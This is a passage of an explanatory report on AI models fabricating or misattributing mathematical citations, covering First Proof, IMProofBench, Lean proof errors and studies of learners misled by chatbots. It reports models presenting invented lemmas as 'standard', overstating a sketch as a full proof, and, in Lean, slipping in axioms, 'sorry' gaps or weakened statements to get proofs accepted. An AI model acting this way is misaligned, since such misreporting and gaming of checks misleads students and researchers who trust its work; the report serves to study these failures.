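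The best answers stated both essentially correctly. Their proofs followed the outline of an earlier paper, as Blumberg's own proof did, but some details were sketchy or garbled. Several weaker runs cited nonexistent lemmas by Michael Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel, and one made up a paper and credited the result to it.

The three are natural names because their work made the slice filtration well known, and Hill is also one of Blumberg's coauthors on the research behind the question. A specialist would find such a citation plausible and would have to look it up to discover the error. This fits the idea that a model cites famous names when it is uncertain, but Blumberg doesn't report how many runs contained this error or which model produced them.

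Question 2, by Paul Nelson of Aarhus University, is a less clear-cut case. It asks whether a single function W can make a certain integral nonzero for every member of a large family, if a second function, V, can differ for each member. ChatGPT found a suitable W and reduced the problem to showing that a simpler integral involving V is not zero. That last step is the hard part, because different contributions to an integral can cancel.

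The simplest case, where the integral becomes a Gauss sum, shows the difficulty. One such sum adds four arrows of length 1, at angles of 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, with the middle two reversed. If all four pointed the same way, their sum would have length 4, but it has length √5, or about 2.24. A proof has to deal with this partial cancellation.

ChatGPT tried to avoid cancellation by choosing V so that the integrand is constant wherever it isn't zero. To get such a V, it cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result". Howe vectors are a real tool, but the cited result requires V to be zero outside a restricted region. Nelson pointed out that this never happens. Multiplying the input of V by a nonzero number multiplies V's value by a nonzero factor, so if V is nonzero at one point, it is also nonzero at every nonzero multiple of that point.

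Nelson's comments leave open whether ChatGPT misstated a true theorem about Howe vectors or invented a result. Either way, the word "standard" discouraged readers from checking the step the proof depended on.

### Real theorems in the wrong setting

Martin Hairer's Question 1 is about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. He asks whether adding the same smooth function to every field gives an equivalent distribution, meaning one in which the same events have probability zero. For example, a bell curve is equivalent to the same curve moved one unit to the right, but a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is not equivalent to one between 2 and 3. The shifted Φ⁴₃ measure is not equivalent to the original.

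Some answers assumed that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field, a simpler distribution without interactions. Because the free field is equivalent to its own shifted version, they validly deduced that the Φ⁴₃ measure is too. But the assumption is false. According to the background Hairer supplied, the corresponding statement is true in two dimensions and fails in three, so the models had in effect used a real theorem without one of its conditions.

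ChatGPT's best answer to the same question instead misrepresented a real source. Hairer, an expert, had posted a note on a personal website that stated the correct result with a very short sketch of a proof. ChatGPT quoted the note and claimed that it contained a detailed proof, but no mathematical journal would accept such a sketch as a proof.

The clearest example of a theorem used outside its conditions comes from Question 7, by Shmuel Weinberger of the University of Chicago. The theorem is about the Euler characteristic, which for a surface made of finitely many flat pieces is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. An octahedron has 6 corners, 12 edges and 8 faces, so its Euler characteristic is 6 − 12 + 8 = 2. Gluing every point to the one directly opposite halves these numbers, giving a new surface with Euler characteristic 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. The octahedron's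 surface covers the new surface twice, and its Euler characteristic is twice as large. In general, if a finite shape is covered n times, the covering shape has n times its Euler characteristic.

Mathematicians can also define the Euler characteristic of many infinite shapes by counting holes instead of pieces, but the rule about coverings can then fail. Weinberger described an infinite shape with Euler characteristic 1 that covers another shape twice. The second shape also has Euler characteristic 1, instead of the 1/2 that the rule implies.

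Some of the attempted proofs used the rule for infinite shapes anyway. If it applied, it would settle Question 7 in a few lines. The question asks whether a certain kind of group can arise from a certain kind of space when the group contains an element that undoes itself. Such an element would make the space's universal cover, a shape with Euler characteristic 1, cover another shape twice. By the rule, that other shape would have an Euler characteristic of 1/2, which is impossible because Euler characteristics are whole numbers.

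### What thirty referees found

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, used ten new problems and graded the answers formally. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", which are programs that call one or more models many times. Two of these, ProofCouncil and the UCLA Moonshot Harness, relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. The third, Princeton's Momus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. (ProofCouncil gave no answer to one problem because of a technical fault.)

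The editors passed 17 solutions, rating them essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. They also listed the citation faults that referees had found. The following table, compiled for this report, combines that list with the editors' decisions.

| Citation faults | Passed (17) | Did not pass (22) |
|---|---|---|
| None listed | 6 | 10 |
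| Missing citations only | 8 | 3 |
| Incorrect citations, with or without missing ones | 3 | 9 |

A citation counts as incorrect here if it is wrong, does not support the claim, or refers to something nonexistent. Most incorrect citations are in solutions that failed, while missing credit is mainly a fault of correct proofs. Referees were told not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions" for bad citations, so those ratings don't explain the pattern. A likelier reason is that a model can use a source to cover a gap in its argument but doesn't need one when the argument is complete.

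The list also understates the problem because it omits the most blatant case. Larry Guth of MIT had asked for a proof of a claim about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the claim, credited it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer in a trivial step. The paper is real but contains no such statement. Guth had proved the claim in unpublished work, so the theorem is true and the error is, strictly speaking, a misattribution, but it is as useless as an invented result to a reader who wants a proof.

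Two systems made similar errors on Problem 3. In this problem, several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability p. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. The value p = 0.4 fails when there are three equal weights. At least two coins must land heads to reach a total weight of 0.4, and the probability of this is only 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

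The solutions from ChatGPT and the UCLA harness each relied on two lemmas that don't appear to be in the sources they cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. They also noted that one of ChatGPT's lemmas was slightly stronger than a version of Csóka's conjecture, which was open at the time.

In Problem 2 of First Proof, Momus misapplied a theorem about strips of paper. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved that a strip can form a Möbius band, with a half twist and its ends joined, only if it is more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. The theorem assumes that paper bends but doesn't stretch. In the problem Schwartz wrote for First Proof, the strip consists of triangles, and the map into space shortens one edge of each triangle and lengthens the other two. The other three systems solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's proof to these maps,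 though with poor attribution.

The hardest error to notice was in ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5, which is about the long-run behavior of a randomly disturbed equation. ChatGPT cited a real result but claimed that it holds everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The exceptions have probability zero and are often harmless, but ruling them out was the main difficulty in this problem, and the misquotation let ChatGPT skip it. According to the report, a non-expert would struggle to find this error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a new approach that all three referees rated essentially flawless.

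Momus made a more obvious false citation for Problem 10. It invented a definition of "proper proximality", a property of certain operator algebras, and supported it with a paper that appeared before anyone had defined the property for algebras of that kind.

The editors listed incorrect citations in six of the ten solutions by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, or seven counting the one to Guth. They listed them in four of the 19 solutions by the two harnesses based on the same model. This suggests that the harnesses' extra work helped, but the ChatGPT run cost $117, compared with $3,186 for ProofCouncil and $4,799 for the UCLA harness. An and colleagues consider a dedicated citation checker essential, but these harnesses had tried to check their citations, and the editors still saw "a lot of failures on this front".

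The solutions also tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest one, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 did this at the crucial step and cited several important works that have nothing to do with the claim. ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem cited two sources for an unproved claim, but one covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

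The third batch, in October 2026, tested stronger models, and First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, two more than its predecessor had in June. But every solution by a system built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, contained major errors. The summary of results reports how many solutions had adequate citations but doesn't separate false citations from missing ones, so it can't show whether invented lemmas have become rarer.

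### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee drew their four failure modes, including fabricated citations and "premise smuggling", from the mathematicians' comments on the first batch. Question 3 is their example of a silently altered problem. It required a random process that settles into a given distribution but isn't defined by the distribution's own formula. The models used a standard recipe that defines the process by that formula. Question 8 is their example of local steps that don't fit together. The models could smooth a surface near each corner but didn't make the local changes compatible.

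To measure fabricated citations and unsupported premises, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer Questions 1, 2 and 5 three times each. They used this weaker model because they had no access to the models in the original test. One run failed, and none of the other eight produced a correct proof.

A program extracted 22 citations from the proofs and searched for them in an online archive of research papers. It matched 16, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee did not confirm that any of the other six were fabricated. This is limited evidence of honest citation because the program accepted a match if a single author's surname or half the words in the title agreed. It once matched a citation in representation theory to a paper about gravitational waves. It also did not check whether a paper contained the cited result. Five of the six unmatched citations were in answers to Question 5,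 where other models had invented lemmas.

One of the accepted citations also looks doubtful. It lists a 2017 *Annals of Mathematics* paper about the slice filtration by Hill, Hopkins and "J. H. Ravenel". Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this a real paper with the wrong initials for Ravenel. But the three authors' famous paper in that journal appeared in 2016 under a different title, so more than the initials may be wrong.

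The unsupported premises were much more conspicuous. A manual reading found at least one in every proof. One proof of Question 1 called the equivalence of the Φ⁴₃ measure and the free field "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Hairer had seen the same false premise in other models' answers.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a detector for such premises. It first searches for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument" and "clearly". A second model then reads each sentence in context and decides whether the claim is nontrivial, essential to the argument and unsupported. The search found six sentences. The second model crashed on one and confirmed the other five, all correctly according to the manual reading. These five sentences came from four of the eight proofs, so the detector missed the other four.

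The missed premises had no telltale phrase. One of them applied another real theorem where its conditions weren't met. The proof used a formula by Hervé Jacquet, Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro and Joseph Shalika for a type of integral, but Nelson's question had added a "twist" to the integral that the formula doesn't cover. To catch this, a detector would have to compare the theorem's conditions with the problem, which requires understanding both.

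Five correct flags out of five is also a small sample. A detector whose flags are right only 55% of the time would get five out of five in about one test in 20. Every proof in the test contained an unsupported premise, so the test could not measure false alarms on sound proofs. Good mathematicians often write "it is well known that", so the detector also needs a test on correct proofs.

The paper is also unreliable as a summary of First Proof. It says that the models were "consistently wrong" and didn't admit ignorance, although the best answers to Questions 9 and 10 were correct and ChatGPT said that it could not answer Question 6. It presents the phrase about a "fundamental result" as part of the original test, but the phrase isn't in Hairer's comments and matches the Gemini 2.5 Flash proof. It also claims that fabricated citations were the dominant failure in First Proof's stronger models,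 but the mathematicians' comments clearly describe invented lemmas or papers only for Question 5. Many of the other failures were gaps, false claims or changed problems. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee use the claim about citations to suggest that stronger models invent sources while weaker ones smuggle in premises.

### How common are invented results?

A larger test, *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough idea of how often models invent results. Mathematicians contributed research-level problems and graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. The benchmark has since grown to 77 problems and includes models from 2026. Graders can mark an answer as "Hallucinated" if it refers to nonexistent theorems, papers or results. They did so for fewer than 20% of each model's answers, though most of the models could search the web. Faulty logic was the most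 common error, affecting 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers.

The 20% is an upper limit on a small sample, with 39 graded answers for GPT-5.4 and 48 for each of the other models in the error analysis. The label is also uncertain. When several people graded the same answers, they agreed on whether to apply it 74.4% of the time. Two graders who each marked 15% of answers at random would agree about as often, because 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Schmitt and colleagues don't report how many answers received the mark in this comparison, so it is unclear how much better than chance the graders did. They found that the second person to grade a solution sometimes marked it wrong because they didn't know that a cited result was real. They expect fewer such mistakes from the main graders, who wrote the problems and know the subject better.

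Graders noticed that models often made just one mistake, such as a simplifying assumption, and confidently presented it as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same false shortcut independently, so a user who gets the same lemma from two models may be too quick to believe it. The models almost never abstained, even on open problems.

Few other tests count invented results separately. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory test, groups invented and misstated theorems under "hallucinated definition". *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports no separate rate either, but it measures a closely related one, how often an AI judge approves a faulty proof. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts and seven models graded them.

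The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, which came closest to them across the widest range of subjects, passed 74.1%, including 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, so about one in six of the proofs it passed was faulty by the experts' standard. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge, passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

Some of the errors involved inventing or ignoring conditions. In one problem about algorithms, models assumed without justification that a graph was finite so that their argument would terminate. In another, about drawing graphs in the plane, they ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. The proofs came from 2025 models, so the error rates are probably out of date. But a model used to check another's citations is still likely to show some of the same leniency.

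### What web search changes

The first batch of First Proof shows that a model that can look up lemmas on the web may still rely on false ones. In Question 7, an answer written with search and one written without it contained the same false lemma, which was, in effect, that a map must leave some point fixed if a quantity called the Lefschetz number is not zero. This is a real theorem for finite shapes, but it fails on an infinite line. Shifting every point on the line one unit to the right leaves no point fixed, yet the Lefschetz number as the answers defined it is −1. In Question 1, ChatGPT found Hairer's online note through search and wrongly quoted it as a full proof.

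The faults in the second batch were somewhat different. The systems could retrieve some papers while they worked. In their summaries, the editors describe many citations of real papers that don't contain the claimed results, but unlike Blumberg in February, they don't describe any paper as nonexistent. This is what one would expect if search prevents fabricated references but not misquotations, though newer models could also explain it. First Proof didn't run the same system with and without search to compare the citations.

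Schmitt and colleagues compared the accuracy of GPT-5's final answers with and without tools. Search alone raised accuracy from 51.9% to 60.3%. When the model could also run code, accuracy fell to 50.4%, perhaps because it treated too many problems as programming tasks. Schmitt and colleagues don't report how the tools affected the model's citations.

A model could look up its premises as well as its citations, so Banerjee and Bhattacharjee go too far when they argue that retrieving sources can prevent invented citations but does nothing about unsupported premises. For example, the Φ⁴₃ measure has long been known not to be equivalent to the free field, an observation Hairer credits to James Glimm. A search could have exposed the false premise before the model built a proof on it. But the model would first have had to doubt the premise, which it called a fundamental result.

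## Invented theorem names in computer-checked proofs

The referees in First Proof had to search the literature to expose invented lemmas, but a proof assistant such as Lean does this in seconds. A Lean proof is a kind of computer program, and every lemma it cites must come from an imported library or from earlier in the same file. If a model cites a lemma that doesn't exist, Lean reports an error at that line and rejects the proof.

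### How Lean looks up a name

Every theorem in Mathlib has an identifier, a name without spaces. For example, `mul_zero` is the theorem that a × 0 = 0. When a proof contains an identifier, Lean looks for a variable, definition or theorem with that name. If it finds a theorem, it checks that the theorem's formal statement fits the step. The statement includes the theorem's conditions, and the proof has to establish each of them. So Lean also catches misapplied theorems, such as a rule for finite shapes used on an infinite one.

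If Lean can't find a name, it reports an "unknown identifier". The name may have been shortened rather than made up. The Lean Language Reference's *About* page for this error lists other causes, such as forgetting to import the right file.

### A name one letter from the real one

A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. The convex hull of a triangle's three corners is the filled-in triangle.

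Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Verification*, collected 200 problems in applied mathematics for Lean. One asks for a proof that the convex hull of a set C is the intersection of all the convex sets that contain C. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, answered in one line:

```lean
exact (convexHull_eq_sInter C).symm
```

The word `exact` supplies a finished proof of the goal, and `.symm` swaps the two sides of an equation. The plan was good because Mathlib contains this fact, but its name there is `convexHull_eq_iInter`, as LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Analysis.Convex.Hull* page shows. Lean rejected the proof because it found no lemma under the spelling with an "s".

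The two letters distinguish two ways of writing an intersection. According to LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Order.SetNotation* page, `sInter` is for a set of sets and `iInter` is for a family of sets labelled by an index. On paper, a mathematician would hardly notice the difference. The error is closest to misnaming, because the fact is real. Changing the letter wouldn't have been enough, because Mathlib's lemma also takes the number system as an input. The correct line is `exact (convexHull_eq_iInter ℝ C).symm`, where ℝ stands for the real numbers.

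Yang and colleagues infer from this example that the model relies on memorized patterns and that its ability to prove theorems is unlikely to carry over to unfamiliar libraries. One line is too little evidence for these conclusions. Their more modest explanation elsewhere in the paper, that the model often identifies the right steps but hasn't memorized the library precisely, fits the example better.

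### Why such names are easy to invent

Mathlib's identifiers follow rules, unlike the famous names of theorems, which are mostly arbitrary. According to Mathlib's naming guide, the rules are meant to help users guess a theorem's name. Most identifiers describe the conclusion, and some add conditions after the word "of". For example, `lt_of_succ_le` is the name for the theorem that a < b follows from a + 1 ≤ b.

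A model can therefore guess an identifier it has never seen, but the rules often allow more than one name. According to the guide, a + b − b = a could be `add_sub_self` or `add_sub_cancel`. The guide also lists both `sInter` and `iInter` as words for intersections, so `convexHull_eq_sInter` follows the rules even though Mathlib has no lemma with that name. Mathlib's definition of the convex hull uses a real lemma called `convex_sInter`, which may have led the model to write `s` instead of `i`, though nobody has tested this.

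People also guess theorem names. Lewis (2020), in *lemma naming*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, describes typing the likely beginning of a name and letting the editor complete it. The editor offers only names that exist, but a model that writes a whole proof in one go gets no such suggestions.

Knowing a theorem's famous name may not help a model guess its formal name. Holub (2025) asked the forum what to call the Fine and Wilf theorem. By this theorem, a long enough sequence that repeats with periods p and q also repeats with their greatest common divisor as a period. (With periods 4 and 6, a length of 8 is enough to guarantee period 2.) Holub had wanted to call the theorem `periodicity_lemma`, but other users recommended names based on its structure, such as `HasPeriod.gcd`. A model that knew the theorem but guessed `fine_wilf` would get an error.

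### From Codex to current provers

In *Towards a Mathematics Formalisation Assistant Using Large Language Models*, Agrawal, Gadgil and colleagues (2022) had Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time, translate 120 statements into Lean. To reduce the chance that Codex had already seen the statements, they included false ones and absurdly specific true ones, such as that every vector space with dimension 2 is finite dimensional. They showed Codex similar statements from Mathlib with each request and used Lean to filter its outputs. Codex translated nearly 75% correctly, but it used Lean 3 spelling, as the examples in its prompt did, so a program had to change names like `division_ring` to Lean 4's `DivisionRing`. Codex did worse on proofs. Agrawal and colleagues tried 13, each two or three paragraphs long, and no output was completely correct, although some were easy to repair.

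About a year later, in another forum thread, *hallucination*, Anand (2023) reported that ChatGPT's proofs for the proof assistant Coq failed mostly because it made up library lemmas. Siddhartha Gadgil, who worked on the Codex study, replied that GPT-4 largely used the correct names once it had seen examples of them. The most common error was still using Lean 3 names.

Outdated names remain a problem because Mathlib's maintainers keep renaming things. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model, with a version of Mathlib almost two years newer than the one its developers had used. Unknown identifiers appeared in 19% of the model's failures, and 93% of those identifiers were real names that had since changed. Counting every unknown identifier as a hallucination would have misclassified nearly all of them.

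Error messages alone did little to help the model correct unknown identifiers. On 18 problems where it had used one, the model repeated the same identifier in about 54% of new attempts when it received only Lean's error message, and in roughly 90% when the prompt contained its failed code. The error message identifies the unknown name but doesn't include the new one.

Other 2026 figures depend heavily on the task. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) tested OpenAI models on translating statements into Lean. Unknown identifiers caused 34% of GPT-5.4's failures on undergraduate mathematics but only 10% on competition problems. For three older models, the figures were 45–50% and 19–21%. The difference is probably because undergraduate statements need more of the library's definitions. One model, for example, wrote `SimpleGroup` for `IsSimpleGroup`.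 The naming rules would have helped here, because they call for "Is" before a noun of this kind.

In proofs, invented names often account for a smaller share of errors. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) classified 4,366 failures, or 7.7% of the total, as hallucination. *Compile to Compress* (2026) found that "unknown identifier" made up 16.3% of a small Kimina prover's error messages on competition problems from miniF2F, and 5.6% on harder ones from the Putnam competition. But Yang and colleagues attributed 47% of 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1 to nonexistent theorems or definitions. These figures are shares of failures or messages, so they don't show how often a model cites a name that doesn't exist. The share can rise as a model improves, if its other errors disappear faster.

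### Searching the library

Since the full list of valid names is available, a model can look up a name before or after using it. *AIProver* (2026) lists "Invented lemma names" first among three mistakes that it says cause most failures, and instructs its model to search Mathlib instead of guessing. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) gives its model one tool that checks whether a name exists and another that finds valid names close to a wrong one.

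*VERITAS* (2026) automates the second kind of search. When Lean reports an unknown name, the system splits the name into words, looks for matches among Mathlib's 176,873 theorems and lemmas, and shows the model the three best. In a trial run on ten theorems, the model used one of the suggestions in 23 of 32 cases. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and using a real theorem name doesn't guarantee a finished proof.

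Searching by the words in the name works best when the guess is nearly right, as with `convexHull_eq_sInter`. If the model has made up the name entirely, the words in it may lead to the wrong lemma. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) instead has a model describe the fact it needs in ordinary language, including the conditions, and search with that description.

Sometimes the library doesn't contain the lemma. *CAM-Bench* (2026) tells the model to write any missing lemma before using it, which turns an invented lemma into one that Lean can check. People also work this way. Yuan and colleagues found that successful proofs either retrieved the right Mathlib result or built the argument step by step.

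### Naming the theorems behind an answer

The theorem names in a Lean proof are part of the proof, which fails without them. But if a model solves a problem in ordinary prose and then lists the theorems it used, the list could be wrong without affecting the answer. Yue and Qu's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, described earlier, is relevant here because the model had to solve the geometry problems as well as name the theorems in the reference proofs.

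The exact formula for their F1 score, where P is the share of listed names that are correct and R is the share of correct names that are listed, is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose the reference proof uses three theorems and the model lists four names, two of them correct. Then precision is 1/2 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. F1 also penalizes listing everything. If a proof uses one theorem and the model lists all 196 in the library, recall is 1 but F1 is only about 0.01.

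| Condition | Easy problems (one step) | Medium problems (two or three steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No list of names | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Right theorems plus 20 others | 0.606 | 0.560 |
| Full list of 196 theorems | 0.243 | 0.314 |
| After training on formal proofs, no list | 0.455 | 0.566 |

Without a list, the model named almost none of the theorems, yet it solved as many problems as usual (about half, in a related test). Training on formal proofs made it much better at naming theorems but worse at solving problems, with the share of correct answers falling to between 35% and 39%.

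A low score doesn't prove that the model reasoned without the theorems, because it may have used one without knowing its identifier or found a valid proof that differs from the reference. In a later experiment, the model described its rules in words, and another model judged the descriptions. Among correct answers, the judge rated 67% of the descriptions fully correct on easy problems, 56% on medium ones and 19% on hard ones. These percentages aren't comparable with F1, and people checked only ten of the judge's verdicts, all from a smaller pilot. But the results support the earlier suggestion that much of the difficulty was in the identifiers.

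A high score doesn't prove that the model used the theorems either, since it could have solved the problem another way and then picked plausible names from the shortlist. Even a written derivation can be poor evidence of sound reasoning. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 examine 195 derivations that reached the correct answer to hard problems, and it judged only 12 to be properly supported. A common fault was applying a theorem without showing that its conditions held. Some of the rejections may be too strict, because about 12% involved details of a diagram that the text didn't fully describe.

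### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem's name suits its statement. It accepts the following file, which the writer made up as an example:

```lean
/-- Fermat's Last Theorem, first proved by Leonhard Euler. -/
theorem fermats_last_theorem (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The statement is that adding zero to a natural number doesn't change it, and `rfl` means that this is true by definition. The name belongs to a far deeper theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Lean treats the name only as a label, and it ignores the false claim about Euler in the first line because that line is a comment. *What's in a Theorem Name?* (Aspinall and Kaliszyk, 2016) mentions developers who name their theorems with consecutive integers or random strings.

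A false theorem name can't make Lean accept an invalid proof. If a later proof cites a theorem named `fermats_last_theorem` that states only n + 0 = n, Lean supplies only that statement, and any step that needs the real theorem fails. But the name can mislead a person who sees that Lean accepted the theorem and doesn't read its statement.

A model can also get an invented lemma past the lookup by declaring it as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Yang and colleagues saw models do this and also leave gaps with `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists everything a theorem assumes, including gaps in the lemmas it relies on. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output, it recommends a stricter tool called comparator, which checks the proof with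 several independent programs and confirms that the theorem's statement exactly matches one in a trusted file.

Somebody still has to write the trusted statement correctly. A formal statement can be true and interesting but easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose the problem is to find the x that makes x² − 6x as small as possible. The answer is 3, but if the formal statement says only that such an x exists, a model can prove it without finding the number. Yang and colleagues observed models taking this kind of shortcut, so their benchmark requires an explicit solution and then a proof about it. The mismatch can also occur in major research. The formal theorem in OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was at first too weak.

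## How wrong labels mislead students and researchers

Human readers depend on a theorem's name, although the proof assistant Lean ignores it. A familiar name suggests that many people have already checked the result, which gives readers a reason to skip the proof. It is also usually sensible not to look up the name, since most names are right and checking every one would take a long time.

Misnaming is also hard to notice because checking that a theorem is true does not reveal that its name is wrong. Suppose a student asks a chatbot which theorem guarantees that a continuous function on a closed interval has a largest value, and it answers "the intermediate value theorem" instead of "the extreme value theorem". A careful student might test the statement on several functions, or even prove it. Every test would succeed because the statement is true, and the student would become more confident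 in the whole answer, including the wrong name.

If the student later searches for a proof of the intermediate value theorem, they will find proofs of a different theorem, that a continuous function takes every value between its values at the two endpoints. In an exam, the student might justify a correct step with the wrong name, or state the wrong theorem when asked for the intermediate value theorem.

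Wrong labels could also make lectures confusing. A lecturer might say that x³ + x − 1 = 0 has a solution between 0 and 1 "by the intermediate value theorem", because x³ + x − 1 equals −1 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between. A student who thinks the theorem is about largest values learns only that the function has a maximum on this interval, which doesn't show that it has a zero. The student can't detect the mix-up by checking the conditions either, since both theorems require a continuous function on a closed interval.

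The wrong name ChatGPT gave the fact about row spaces could have had similar effects. All of these harms are plausible, but no experiments appear to have measured them. Studies of learners have tested chatbots that make other kinds of error.

### Learners who miss a chatbot's errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic being discussed. While working on practice problems, 177 college students and adult learners could ask the chatbot anything and consult an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem with any response by clicking a button under it, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

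Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from the university where Tiffany Li teaches. Those who encountered errors averaged 25–30% on the practice problems, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some participants saw no need to check an answer unless it conflicted with what they already knew, which does little to protect a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, and Li thinks its eloquent, confident tone encouraged this. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in accuracy.

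The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Some participants may also have noticed an error without pressing the button. A wrong theorem name would probably lower practice scores much less than a wrong fact, because a student can apply a theorem correctly under any name. But the wrong name might be even harder to detect, since it usually doesn't lead to a visibly wrong answer.

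In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues report a randomized trial in mathematics that seems at first to contradict these results. They assigned 252 learners to four groups, each of which solved twelve problems. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received feedback that was always wrong, and one received none. The group with accurate feedback learned more than the group with none, but so did the group whose feedback was always wrong. That group also spent more time on the problems and was more confused.

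Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. If so, the two studies are compatible, because the errors did the most damage when learners missed them. Learners soon have reason to doubt feedback that is always wrong, but not a chatbot that gives one wrong name among twenty right ones. Half-wrong feedback is closer to what a real chatbot gives, and the group that received it did not gain significantly more than the group with no feedback. With only about 63 people in each group, any difference could be due to chance. The published summary also contradicts itself on whether learners found bad feedback more or less useful.

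The harm depends on how often a tutor makes mistakes, and measured error rates differ widely. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised sessions with LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. Reviewers found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 6.99% of 2,389 pieces of feedback on statistics exams. The errors ranged from single wrong words to plainly false explanations of statistical concepts. The rate was about 11% when the student's answer was incorrect and less than 3% when it was correct, so the errors mostly affected students who needed help.

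Changing the chatbot's style helps somewhat. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li's team found that shorter responses made logical errors easier to detect but did not lead participants to consult other resources more often. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, participants adopted fewer of its wrong answers, though the effects on learning were mixed. If a chatbot hedges every theorem name, however, a student can't tell which ones to look up.

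None of these experiments tested theorem names. Researchers could do so directly by teaching two groups the same true statement, giving one group the right name and the other a wrong name. A week later, they could ask both groups to state the named theorem, find a proof of it and follow an argument that cites it.

### Experts reading about their own papers

Experts have the knowledge that students lack, but they don't necessarily apply it to citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each expert chose three of their own papers and asked twelve questions about them. Mixtral-8x7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, answered the questions after being given relevant passages from the papers.

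Each expert then judged the answers in a two-part, two-hour session. In the first part, they thought aloud as they read the answers and pointed out any faults they noticed. All ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted their work, but only one noticed false citation information, and that was by chance, because the error was in the expert's own name. In the second part, they worked through a list of questions about specific types of error, and eight identified false citation information.

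The list may not explain all of the increase from one to eight. The second part always came after the first, so the experts had already read the answers once, and no comparison group reread them without a list. Asking the experts about invented citations also suggested to them that there were some to find.

The count is also uncertain, as the table of results gives eight experts while the text names only five. The table's second column also seems to include only new discoveries, since the number for misinterpretation falls from ten to zero. Martin-Boyle and colleagues are suitably cautious and write that the list "appeared to help".

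The study tested an old model, so it provides little evidence of how often current systems get citations wrong. The experts read closely for the science but overlooked the bibliographic details, even in answers about their own papers, and this finding is less likely to be out of date. A mathematician might likewise check a theorem's statement and ignore its name, though the study didn't test this.

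### Papers that don't exist

Some false references get past authors and reviewers and end up in the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to count them, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, mostly from 2020 to 2025.

They searched for each cited title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and correct titles that their software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked for in Google Scholar.

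Even before ChatGPT, some real references didn't turn up in any search. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had failed in 2021 and 14 in every 1,000 in 2025, they would estimate that 4 in every 1,000 were hallucinated, without identifying which ones. Their actual estimates for August 2025 were as follows.

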